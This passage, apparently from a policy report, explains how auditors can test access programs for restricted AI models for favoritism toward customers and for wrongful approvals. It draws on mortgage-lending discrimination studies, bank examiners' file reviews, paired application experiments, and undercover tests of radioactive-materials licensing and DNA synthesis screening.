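But the files may be misleading. Suppose 200 of the 600 customers whose files show strong controls seemed to have weak ones when they first applied, and an account manager then told them what to write. Suppose also that reviewers approved 90% of those 200, the same share as for the rest of the 600. If the auditor moves the 200 to the weak group, the program approved 280 of 400 customers with weak controls, or 70%, compared with 50% for other applicants.

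The auditor should therefore compare the first version of each application with the last. If customers only improved the wording, some of the approvals were probably wrongful grants. If they fixed their security on the account manager's advice, the grants were correct, but the program still favored customers unless other applicants could get the same help.

### Regression and the Boston mortgage study

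Splitting works well for one criterion. With ten yes-or-no criteria there would be 1,024 possible combinations, or about two requests for each. Regression gets around this by estimating the effect of every factor at once. For the invented program, a simple version would be:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × strong + c × customer

Here p is the chance of approval, "strong" is 1 for an applicant with strong controls and 0 otherwise, and "customer" is 1 for an applicant that is a customer and 0 otherwise. The table gives a = 0, b = 2.2 and c = 0. An applicant with weak controls has a 50% chance of approval and one with strong controls has a 90% chance, whether or not it is a customer. If c were clearly above zero, customers would be approved more often than other applicants with the same controls.

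The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston used this method to look for racial discrimination in mortgage lending. Data for 1990 showed that US lenders turned down black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debts and other things they consider. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1992), Munnell, Browne and colleagues therefore asked 131 lenders for 38 more pieces of information about each application. Their final sample had 2,340 white applicants and 722 black or Hispanic ones.

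The extra information explained much of the gap, but not all of it. Accounting for it reduced the ratio of denial rates from 2.7 to about 1.6. Lenders turned down 11% of white applicants, and the model predicted that they would have turned down 17% of black and Hispanic applicants with the same finances and properties.

The four-fifths rule would have missed this because, even before any adjustment, lenders approved 72% of the black and Hispanic applicants in the final sample and 90% of the white ones, a ratio just above the rule's threshold of 0.80.

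Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with flawless records, so the difference in approval rates came from applicants with some flaw, who were more than 80% of the total. Lenders seemed more willing to overlook a flaw in a white applicant than the same flaw in a minority applicant. Bostic (1996), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, also found significant racial gaps only among marginal applicants. Favoritism in an access program is also easiest to hide in borderline cases, so the auditor should compare approval rates separately for those cases.

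### The criticisms and the replies

Critics attacked almost every part of the Boston study. Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote the study, answered them at length in 1995. They were defending their own work, but they reran many of the calculations with the critics' changes.

The most persistent objection was that minority borrowers should have defaulted less often if lenders had held them to a higher standard, yet foreclosure rates were similar in white and minority neighborhoods. Browne and Tootell answered with an invented example in which lenders accept white applicants with a default risk of up to 5% but minority applicants only up to 4%. The minority borrowers still default slightly more often (2.4% against 2.3%) because a smaller share of them are very safe. Similarly, a developer could not rule out favoritism toward its customers by showing that they misuse the model no more often than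 other users.

Another dispute was about what to control for. Some critics added the lenders' answers to a question about whether each applicant's credit history met their guidelines, which reduced the estimated effect of race. Browne and Tootell objected that lenders had answered after deciding, and had marked some rejected applicants as failing even though they had almost no credit problems. The answers largely restated the decisions. An access program might have a similar variable, such as a reviewer's overall trust score. If reviewers gave rivals low scores because they were rivals, controlling for the score would hide the bias.

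Two critics also wanted to control for an applicant's past dealings with the lender. This may be reasonable in a study of race, but in an access audit it could hide the favoritism towards customers that the auditor is looking for.

Three economists argued that the estimated effect of race could be too large because applicants negotiate. For example, someone about to be rejected can offer a larger down payment. Browne and Tootell doubted that many buyers could do this, since the typical recent buyer had only about $1,000 in easily accessible savings. They also noted that others saw negotiation as a source of discrimination, because lenders might coach white applicants and leave them with "thicker files". The Boston data could not show whether lenders did this, but saved drafts and emails could reveal similar coaching in an access audit.

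A critic who had seen bank examiners' notes wrote that 57% of the applicants' files contained serious errors. Many of these were disagreements about definitions. For example, he objected to counting applicants as denied when they had turned down a lender's counteroffer. With his corrections, the effect of race remained large, but it became insignificant when he relabeled some denials as approvals. A developer could do the same by counting firms as approved when they asked for the Advanced tier and got Standard.

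The replies did not settle the argument. *Mortgage Lending to Minorities* (Day and Liebowitz, 1998) found that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once the worst irregularities in the data were removed. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Harrison, 1998) attributed the Boston result to invalid statistical methods and also found no significant evidence of discrimination. The Boston researchers answered the criticisms about foreclosures and many of the supposed errors well, but their 17% figure depends on a model that other economists rejected.

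Newer data suggest a smaller gap. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential application data, including recommendations from software that was not given applicants' race. Differences in applicants' risk explained most of the gap in denial rates. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, some of which came from risks the researchers could not observe. Lending has changed since 1990, so the Boston estimate may still have been right for that year, but the newer result suggests that an auditor should be slow to call an unexplained gap favoritism. The Boston researchers were not allowed to see the lenders' files, but an access auditor could read the application files to find out what the regression missed.

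### When there are only six rivals

The Boston dispute also showed that a large sample can easily become small when it is narrowed to a subgroup. One critic limited the data to a group of applications in which lenders had rejected only 14 minority applicants, and showed that the racial effect disappeared if he removed six of those 14.

Many access audits will start with numbers that small. Suppose a program approved 2 of 6 rivals (33%) and 28 of 40 other applicants (70%). The ratio is 0.48, far below four fifths. To see whether chance could explain it, imagine handing out the 30 approvals at random among the 46 applicants. The probability that the rivals would get two or fewer is:

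p = [C(30,0) × C(16,6) + C(30,1) × C(16,5) + C(30,2) × C(16,4)] / C(46,6) ≈ 0.10

C(30,2), for example, is the number of ways to choose 2 of the 30 approved applicants. This is a Fisher's exact test, and it is one-sided because it counts only outcomes at least this bad for the rivals. A program that treated rivals like everyone else would produce such a result about one time in ten. Auditors usually want a probability below one in 20 before they rule out chance.

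A single decision changes the p-value considerably. If the program had approved one rival instead of two, p would be about 0.02, and if it had approved three, about 0.30. The auditor should therefore report that six requests are too few to tell whether the program treated rivals fairly. If the next year brought the same numbers, the combined p-value would be about 0.02. Until then, the auditor will probably learn more from reading the four denied rivals' files than from any statistical test.

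### What New York's hiring law produced

New York City requires some companies to publish approval-rate ratios. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021) requires employers that use certain software to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit comparing the results by sex, race and ethnicity. According to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), since July 2023 employers have had to commission the audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. Fines start at $500.

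The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a program with 2,000 requests, this rule could exclude 39 rivals, who might be the group of most interest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may also leave out certain time periods if it discloses the omission. Under the same rule, an access program could drop the weeks around a launch, when lobbying is probably heaviest.

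For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so someone who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law or decided that it did not apply.

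In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

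A rule for access programs could avoid part of this problem by naming the programs it covers and requiring any developer that claims an exemption to publish its reasons.

### US disparate-impact rules in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is part of US disparate-impact law, which the federal government is now trying to dismantle. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but hurts one group more than another, and it can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the way the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies disparate-impact law to hiring, including through the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. Former leaders of federal employment agencies replied that the opinion relied heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice had joined, according to Husch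 Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was at the White House for review in October, and the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The law itself has not changed, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and under state and local laws.

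The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April rule removed disparate impact from the bureau's regulation on equal credit and narrowed the protection against discouraging applicants. It took effect on July 21. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law.

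These changes have little direct effect on access audits, which the laws never covered, and the calculations remain useful. Ogletree Deakins describes comparing outcomes between groups as a statistical method rather than a legal theory, and says the data can also help prove intentional discrimination, which is closer to favoritism. But an auditor who uses the 0.80 threshold should call it a rule of thumb and not cite the guidelines as authority for it.

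## Comparing similar applicants who got different answers

An auditor can't tell from an unexplained gap in approval rates which decisions were wrong, and a program with six rivals has too few requests to show a reliable gap. Comparative file review, which US bank examiners use to compare similar borrowers who got different answers, works with fewer cases. The instructions are in the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve Board and two other regulators issued in 2009.

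### What counts as evidence

Overt evidence is a lender's open use of a prohibited factor, such as a credit card limit of $750 for people aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for people over 30. A lender's statement can be enough even if the lender never acts on it. In an access program, the equivalent would be an email telling reviewers to keep a competitor out.

Comparative evidence is a difference in treatment that legitimate factors don't fully explain. In one of the procedures' examples, a lender found a court judgment in a non-minority couple's credit report, talked to them about it, learned that the court had since vacated it, and made the loan. The lender also found adverse information about a minority couple, but denied their application without asking them about it. Examiners don't have to prove that such a lender meant to discriminate.

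The procedures also describe disparate impact, such as when a $60,000 minimum loan shuts out many minority applicants. The OCC told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, and the FDIC and the credit union regulator NCUA had done the same by early September. An access program could have this kind of effect if it required an expensive security certificate that few small firms hold. The problem would then be the rule itself, while comparing files mainly tests how reviewers applied it.

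### Choosing the files

Examiners begin with a "focal point", a combination of product, place, period and groups to compare. For an access program, it might be all requests for the Advanced tier under version 3 of the criteria, comparing rivals with other applicants. Good focal points are those where the criteria are vague, exceptions are common, or nobody recorded why an exception was made.

The number of files depends on how many decisions the lender made in the past year:

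| Type of file | Decisions in the year | Files to read |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in the group that may have been treated worse | 5 to 50 | All |
| | 51 to 150 | 51 to 100 |
| | More than 150 | 75 to 150 |
| Approvals in the comparison group | 20 to 50 | 20 to 50 |
| | 51 to 250 | 51 to 125 |
| | More than 250 | 100 to 300 |

In the invented program that denied 440 non-customers and approved 640 customers, an auditor would read at least 75 of the denials and 100 of the approvals. The program with six rivals denied only four of them, one fewer than the minimum of five. Examiners may still look at such a case if the pattern is stark, such as when a lender approved almost all of 100 applicants in one group and none of four in the other. The OCC's booklet for examiners, *Fair Lending*, treats a clear difference between just two files as a potential violation.

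Examiners then exclude the applicants who were obviously qualified or obviously unqualified and keep the marginal ones. According to the FDIC's manual, a denial may be marginal if the applicant narrowly missed the requirement, or if the denial came unusually quickly for a reason that normally takes time to check. An approval may be marginal if a required step was skipped or the applicant needed unusual help. Because the sample is targeted, examiners can't use the results to estimate an error rate.

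### The benchmark

For each reason for denial, examiners rank the denied applicants by how close they came to meeting that requirement and use the closest as the benchmark. Any approved applicant who was no better on that point is an "overlap", which the lender has to explain. If every approved applicant was better than the benchmark, the lender has nothing to explain unless some of them also got more help.

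Suppose four firms apply to a cyber program with four criteria: a verified identity, a client contract that supports the stated work, security logs kept for 90 days, and use of the model only by the applicant's own staff.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approved | Approved | Denied | Denied |
| Identity checks | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Stated work, with contract | Testing hospital networks | Testing bank networks | Testing city networks | Testing airport networks |
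| Security controls | Logs kept 60 days | Logs kept 120 days | Logs kept 75 days | Logs kept 120 days |
| End users | Own staff | Own staff | Own staff | Own staff and clients |
| Reason for denial | | | Security controls | End users |
| Tie to the developer | Large customer | None | None | None |

Birch and Dogwood look similar, but Dogwood wanted to let its clients use the model. The criteria forbid this, and neither of the approved firms asked for it, so the criteria explain why Birch and Dogwood got different answers.

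Log retention doesn't explain why Alder got in and Cedar didn't, because Alder kept its logs for only 60 days and Cedar for 75. Cedar is therefore the benchmark for security controls, and Alder is an overlap. An auditor who read only Cedar's file would have found nothing wrong, because Cedar fell short of the required 90 days. The OCC's booklet makes the same point about loans. The comparison is meant to show whether the bank decided similar applications differently, not whether it decided any one of them correctly.

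If the developer explains that the reviewer counted copies of the logs that Alder's cloud provider kept for another 30 days, the auditor should count Cedar's copies too. Bank examiners make the same kind of adjustment. Suppose a lender counted one applicant's overtime pay, which lowered the share of that applicant's income going to debt to 42%. If counting overtime would have lowered a denied applicant's share from 46% to 41%, the examiners use 41% in the comparison.

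Cedar's provider also keeps copies for 30 days, for a total of 105 days, but the reviewer never asked about them. The program wrongly denied Cedar if copies count, or wrongly approved Alder if they don't. The auditor can report that the program made a mistake without deciding whether copies count.

It is harder to tell from one pair whether this was favoritism, because Alder may have had a more careful reviewer. The auditor would look at every firm that seemed to keep its logs too briefly and check whether the reviewer had asked about copies. If reviewers asked 9 of 12 customers but only 2 of 15 other firms, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the customers' favor only about one time in 500.

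### Favors that leave the outcome looking normal

Lenders don't have to help applicants, but if they help some, they may not discriminate in choosing which ones. OCC examiners count extra days and extra effort as help, and record any help next to each applicant's income and debt figures. An access auditor could add a similar column for help to the table above.

Saved drafts and emails can reveal that the developer's staff helped an applicant with the form, and so can shared wording. If five customers describe their security controls in the same three sentences, somebody at the developer probably wrote them.

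Auditors can easily overlook requests for missing papers because they look like ordinary good service. Corvane Security, the invented firm from the earlier example, was denied in September because the only contract it submitted covered 20 months, and it was approved a month later with an older one. Reviewer 12's denial was correct on the evidence, but one email asking for older contracts might have made it unnecessary. Under the FDIC's manual, a denial is marginal if the lender failed to take reasonable steps to get the information it needed. The auditor should list every file with a gap in the evidence and note whether the reviewer asked about it, how many times, and how long the applicant had to answer. The list should include files that the developer closed as incomplete. Bank examiners may count such files as denials if the missing item would have been a reason to deny.

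To find waived requirements, the auditor checks each approved file against every criterion and marks each criterion for which the file has no evidence. Some waivers are sensible. For example, a volunteer who maintains important open-source code may have no business registration. But the program should have recorded the exception and given it to other volunteers in the same position.

The auditor checks whether some applicants got faster handling by measuring the time from a complete application to a decision. The auditor compares only requests for the same tier in the same period, so that a rush of applications after a launch doesn't distort the result. Bank examiners also compare waiting times among applicants denied for the same reason.

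Escalation to an executive may leave a message in the file, but often the only trace is that the request moved to a different reviewer or that someone reopened it after a draft denial. A second look is not improper in itself. The FDIC allows lenders to recheck proposed denials of minority applicants, as long as they only check that the normal standards were applied. An access program could recheck every proposed denial in the same way. Giving a second look only to applicants who know a vice president is favoritism, even if the vice president never asks for a particular answer.

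An access audit should not copy the lending method's treatment of favors for important customers. According to the FDIC's manual, a bank can legally make an "accommodation loan" to an unqualified person referred by an important customer while denying a similar minority applicant who has no such connection. Such favors are the main thing to look for in an access audit, so an explanation that would satisfy a bank examiner could be evidence of favoritism.

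### Few applicants match

Requests for restricted models vary more than mortgage applications. If an auditor graded applicants from one to five on each of four criteria, there would be 625 possible profiles. If applicants were spread evenly across those profiles, there would be about a one-in-six chance that any of the four denied rivals in the earlier example exactly matched any of the 28 approved non-rivals.

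The benchmark method compares applicants on the reason for denial, so they don't have to match exactly. Cedar and Alder tested different kinds of networks, but that difference had nothing to do with their logs. It could still matter if the developer argued that hospitals needed help more urgently than cities. Examiners accept such "close calls" when applicants have different strengths that underwriters could reasonably weigh differently, but not when the applicants are identical or the lender counts a strength for one group and ignores it for another. The auditor would therefore check whether the program had relaxed its log requirement for other hospital testers.

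Business loans have a similar problem, but the procedures handle them differently. Examiners take up to ten denials from the past three months and ten similar approvals, and compare each file with the lender's written standards before comparing the files with each other. This is probably the better model for most access programs, because an auditor can find a waived requirement even when no denied applicant resembles the approved one. If there are too few files, examiners can go further back, but an access auditor could go back only to the last change in the criteria.

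Finding no overlaps is weak evidence of fairness when there were few similar applicants to compare.

### Explanations that arrive later

A developer that sees Alder's and Cedar's files side by side has a strong incentive to find a difference. It might say, perhaps correctly, that Cedar's description of its work was vague. Under the interagency procedures, however, a legitimate reason clears the lender only if it was clearly the actual basis for the denial at the time. An examiner who notices a weakness in the file is not allowed to assume that the underwriter noticed it too.

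Examiners record every explanation the lender gives. The OCC has them put questions in writing, ask for written answers, and have at least two examiners present at these discussions. If the developer first blames Cedar's logs and then, after seeing Alder's file, blames the description of Cedar's work, the auditor's report should include both answers.

The auditor can also test whether the new reason applied to other applicants. If Birch's description was just as vague, vagueness doesn't explain Cedar's denial. The auditor can check a claim that a reviewer misunderstood the rule in the same way, because a real misunderstanding should have affected customers and non-customers alike. When a lender cites a "gut feeling", examiners ask what fact or event caused it. There often is one, such as a reference who didn't return calls, and it may be a good reason that nobody wrote down.

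In the remaining cases, the explanation is plausible but no evidence from the time of the decision supports it. A bank regulator may find discrimination if it doesn't believe the lender. An access auditor has no such legal power, and should report the difference as unexplained instead of calling it favoritism.

### Programs that admit by invitation

If a developer chooses participants itself, as Anthropic did with the launch partners of Project Glasswing, there may be no denied applicants and therefore no benchmark. Bank examiners face a similar problem when lenders send pre-approved offers. They find out what criteria the lender used to choose recipients and read any instructions it gave the companies that supplied the mailing lists.

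An auditor could ask for the criteria behind an invitation list and apply them to organizations not on it. For Glasswing, that might mean estimating how many people an attack on each security company's code would affect, then looking for uninvited companies that scored higher than invited ones. The comparison can show that an uninvited company fit the program's stated purpose as well as an invited one. But a company that never applied has supplied no evidence about its security, so the auditor can't say it would have qualified.

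### Criteria too vague to apply

All these comparisons depend on the criteria being definite. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, call for "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for deciding whether users are legitimate. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks. Under the framework, users face stricter checks for riskier tools, and stricter checks to download a whole model than to use it through an interface the developer controls.

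| Risk of the tool | Use through an interface | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users | Such users with a reason to use the tool |
| High | Such users with a reason to use the tool | Such users with a specific project that requires it |

The framework also lists evidence for each step. An institutional email address and a recognizable employer help show that a user is legitimate. To establish a reason for access, a developer might check a government ID and the applicant's publications. For a specific project, it could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. An auditor could check most of this evidence from a file.

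Carter and Butchello also warn that measures of legitimacy often favor well-resourced, established institutions, and several experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria for that reason. Flexibility can conflict with consistency, and the framework partly solves this by accepting several kinds of evidence for the same point. But it also accepts "a reasonable explanation" from applicants who have none of that evidence, which could help a new laboratory in a poor country or a well-connected applicant with no record. The auditor should read every file in which a reviewer accepted an explanation instead of documents, and look for applicants who gave a similar explanation and were rejected.

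One of OpenAI's factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, is much vaguer. A reviewer could deny one small hospital because it is too small to matter and approve another because small hospitals need the most help. Both decisions fit the criterion, so the auditor can't call either wrongful. Bank examiners treat vague standards as a warning sign. If a lender's own standards are unclear, examiners can use common industry standards to identify marginal approvals, but cybersecurity access programs don't yet have such standards.

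Suppose reviewers used a written criterion to deny 30 applicants, and for 12 of them the auditor finds an approved applicant with the same relevant facts. The auditor can report that something other than the criterion made the difference in those 12 cases, even if the files don't show whether it was the reviewers' personal views or a favor. If nearly all the approved applicants in these pairs were customers, favoritism becomes the more likely explanation.

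A developer worried about impostors can keep its public criteria general and put the details in confidential guidance for reviewers. It can share that guidance with the auditor, who would judge decisions against it. If the guidance is as vague as the public criteria, the auditor should report that as a finding and list the denials that nobody can show to be right or wrong.

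## Sending test applications

Real applicants usually differ in several ways, so when an auditor compares their files, the developer can often find some difference to explain the outcome. In a paired test, the auditor instead prepares two applications that differ in only one factor, such as whether the applicant is a customer, and sends both to the same decision-maker. If the customers consistently do better, the auditor can attribute the difference in outcomes to that factor.

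### Counting the pairs that split

Suppose an auditor sends 100 pairs to an access program, with one customer in each pair.

| | Other applicant approved | Other applicant denied |
|---|---|---|
| Customer approved | 55 | 16 |
| Customer denied | 4 | 25 |

The estimated effect of being a customer is:

effect = (a − b) / n

Here a is the number of pairs in which reviewers approved only the customer, b is the number in which they approved only the other applicant, and n is the total number of pairs. With a = 16, b = 4 and n = 100, the effect is (a − b) / n, or 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

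Only the 20 split pairs can show which applicant the reviewers preferred. The 80 pairs with matching outcomes add nothing to a − b, though they make the estimated effect smaller. If being a customer made no difference, each split would be like a coin toss, and 16 or more of 20 would favor the customer only about 0.6% of the time. The two reviewers in the re-decision example also disagreed on 20 of 100 files, but their disagreements split ten and ten, as expected from noise without favoritism.

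To get below a one-in-20 chance, the auditor needs at least five split pairs, all in the same direction. That takes about 25 pairs if a fifth of them split. Borderline applications split most often, because reviewers tend to approve both copies of an excellent application and deny both copies of a hopeless one. Waiting times can also reveal a difference in treatment when both applicants get the same decision, for example if the customer was approved in three days and the other applicant in twelve.

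### Two résumé experiments

The best-known tests of this kind concern hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a typically white or typically black name, so the two groups were otherwise alike on average. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. According to J-PAL, a research center that summarizes field experiments, employers who advertised themselves as equal opportunity discriminated as much as the others.

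That experiment measured discrimination across a job market, but an access auditor wants to know about one program. Kline, Rose and Walters came closer to this in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, which measured discrimination at individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, up to 1,000 to each. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost replies.

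Even 1,000 applications give only a rough measure of the gap in one company's reply rates. If a company replied to a quarter of its applicants, 500 applications with each kind of name would measure its gap to within about five points, a margin more than twice the average gap. With 108 companies and the usual 5% threshold, about five would appear to discriminate by chance even if none did. Kline and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the companies they identified. At a rate of 5%, they identified 23 companies, about one of which would be a mistake.

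The researchers did not name the employers at first. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) named 97 of them and gave them grades instead of exact ranks, because many companies' results were too close to rank reliably.

There was no significant gap between men and women on average, but some companies preferred women and others preferred men. Likewise, if one reviewer of access requests favors customers and another distrusts them, an auditor who combines their decisions may find no bias. The tests can also indicate that a suspected factor has little effect. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* found that membership of a political club made no significant difference to replies.

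### The objection of Heckman and Siegelman

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that such tests can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists. Some of their criticism concerned tests with actors, who are never exactly alike. Written applications solve that problem, but the results can still mislead if the decider is more certain about one group of applicants than another.

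Suppose a program requires a security score of 60, and a customer and a stranger each send an application that suggests a score of 70. The reviewer knows from experience that true scores typically differ from those suggested by applications by 5 points for customers and 15 for strangers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the customer has a 98% chance of meeting the requirement and the stranger has a 75% chance. A reviewer who wants to be 90% sure will approve only the customer, even though the reviewer expects both to score 70.

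With weaker applications, the result reverses. If both applications suggest a score of 55, the customer has a 16% chance of meeting the requirement and the stranger has a 37% chance, so a lenient reviewer who approves anyone with at least a one-in-three chance would approve only the stranger. The auditor could therefore report favoritism in either direction, depending on how strong the test applications were.

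Economists later found a way to correct for this, using applications of varying quality. If better evidence raises customers' chances much more than strangers', the reviewers may be more certain about customers, and the auditor can estimate how much of the gap that explains. The correction assumes that reviewers give the same evidence equal weight for both groups. Most earlier experiments lacked the data for it, but Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied quality. They found that better résumés brought 30% more callbacks for white names and no significant increase for black names.

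An access auditor should send weak and strong applications as well as borderline ones, even though pairs of weak or strong applications will receive different decisions less often. A reviewer's uncertainty harms applicants whatever its cause.

### Undercover tests of radioactive materials licensing

An auditor looks for wrongful grants by sending an application that the program should deny. GAO has done this several times with US licenses for radioactive materials. In 2007 it reported that its investigators had obtained a genuine license for a fictitious business.

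In a later test, which GAO reported in 2016, investigators applied to three regulators on behalf of three invented companies. Two refused, but the third granted a license, and the investigators then secured commitments to buy a dangerous quantity of material.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, investigated what went wrong. According to its *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the two regulators that refused had visited the sites, found inadequate safety facilities and asked for missing information. The third used essentially the same guidance, but its reviewer did not follow all the procedures. The failure was at least partly in how the reviewer applied the rules, so an auditor who only read the rules would have missed it.

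If one of three test applications succeeds, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But that one success proves that an unqualified applicant can get through, so the regulator can look for the cause without waiting for more.

Starting in 2020, GAO used five shell companies to test whether the system still had the earlier weaknesses. NRC staff learned of the investigation only in March 2022. In its public report that July, GAO recommended that sellers verify more licenses with the authorities, but it put the details of the test in a restricted version. An access auditor could also publish its results and recommendations while withholding details that would help impostors.

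### Testing companies that sell DNA

Like AI developers, companies that make synthetic DNA have to judge whether a customer can be trusted with something dangerous. Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested them by ordering DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 companies, 36 shipped despite warning signs about the customer, and only one noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to Genetic Literacy Project (2024). UNMC, a medical center in Nebraska, reported that the test covered practices in October 2023. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt called obtaining the material "surprisingly easy".

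The 36 shipments don't show how many companies would have trusted this customer if they had known what they were selling. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) reviews guidance under which companies check every customer's identity but investigate whether the customer is legitimate only if the order contains a worrying sequence. If companies worked this way in 2023, one that failed to recognize the DNA would have had no reason to look closely at the buyer.

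The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research association, planned a test of how DNA synthesis companies screen orders. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* proposed combining different kinds of customers with sequences of different risk, to separate the effect of the customer from that of the sequence. EBRC wanted the companies and law enforcement to help design the test, and planned to report the results anonymously.

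*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, says the method of a 2025 study of DNA companies was "hotly debated", but that several unpublished studies support the conclusion that screening is too weak. Its authors collaborated on one of those studies and work for an organization that funds screening projects, so they aren't neutral. Outsiders can't check the unpublished results, which stay private partly so attackers don't learn which companies to use.

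The US government is adopting this kind of testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test DNA suppliers' defenses instead of relying on the suppliers' own statements, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The policy was issued on November 5, 2026, takes full effect in October 2027, and covers only purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding.

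A test application needs a definite right answer, which is hard to set when an AI developer's criteria are vague. The DNA industry has the same problem. Carter and colleagues write that standards for checking customers are still too unsettled to certify a company as compliant. Warning signs can also mislead. For example, legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, although they work at well-established universities. The auditor should therefore include unusual applicants who qualify, because a program tested only with suspicious applicants could get a perfect score by denying everyone unusual.

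### Why AI access programs are harder to test

Sending test applications to an AI developer is riskier than sending invented résumés to employers, who lose a few minutes answering each one. A developer that approves an invented security firm may give the auditor access to a model that can break into computer networks. Even if the auditor is honest, somebody could steal the account.

Most invented applicants would not get that far, because the programs check government IDs, business registrations or client references. An auditor could pass those checks only with forged documents, which would probably be illegal. A denial would also be hard to interpret, because the reviewer might have spotted the forgery.

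Reviewers would notice repeated applications too. The 100 pairs in the example above would be a tenth of all requests to a program that receives 2,000 a year. A burst of similar requests from unknown firms would look like an attack, and reviewers might then become stricter with real newcomers.

An auditor can't invent some factors in a test application. A developer knows who its investors are, and its reviewers probably know its main rivals, so for these groups the auditor has to rely mostly on comparing real applicants' files.

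### A version that could work

A smaller test could avoid most of these problems if the developer cooperated and real organizations took part. The partners might be security firms and university laboratories that would like access and would use it as they describe. They would apply in their own names with genuine documents. For the invented program whose Advanced tier requires two years' experience and a named officer, the auditor could run three tests:

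| Test application | Correct treatment | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A firm with 14 months' experience applies for the Advanced tier | Denial | A wrongful grant |
| A firm meets every criterion but has a plain website and no well-known clients | Approval | A wrongful denial |
| Qualified firms apply through the web form or an account manager, as decided by lot | The same approval rate and waiting time by either route | Favoritism towards applicants with contacts |

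The last test uses random assignment, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with names, so the auditor doesn't need two identical firms.

The program's leadership would authorize the tests in writing, but reviewers and account managers would not know about them. HHS, the US health department, already advises DNA suppliers to test their sequence screening periodically, either themselves or with outside partners. The leaders of an access program should know when the tests will run and what safety rules apply, but not the test partners' names, because an executive who knew the names could warn the reviewers. US officials would also have to agree to any tests of Anthropic's Specialized Access, since the government helps review each case.

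One engineer outside the review team would need the list of test accounts to block them from using the restricted model. The engineer should set up the block and test it on a harmless feature before the partners apply. If a reviewer approves a test application, the auditor records the decision and cancels the access before anyone activates it. Afterwards the auditor checks the logs to confirm that no test account reached the model. A program that activates access automatically would have to add a delay between approval and activation, or skip the test.

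The auditor should also publish a fingerprint of the partner list before the test, using the method described earlier for decision records. Otherwise a developer that had approved an unqualified firm could later claim the firm was part of the test. When the test ends, the developer should mark the test applications in its register so that they don't distort its approval rates. It should also let partners apply again without penalty, since a denial on file could hurt a firm that later qualifies.

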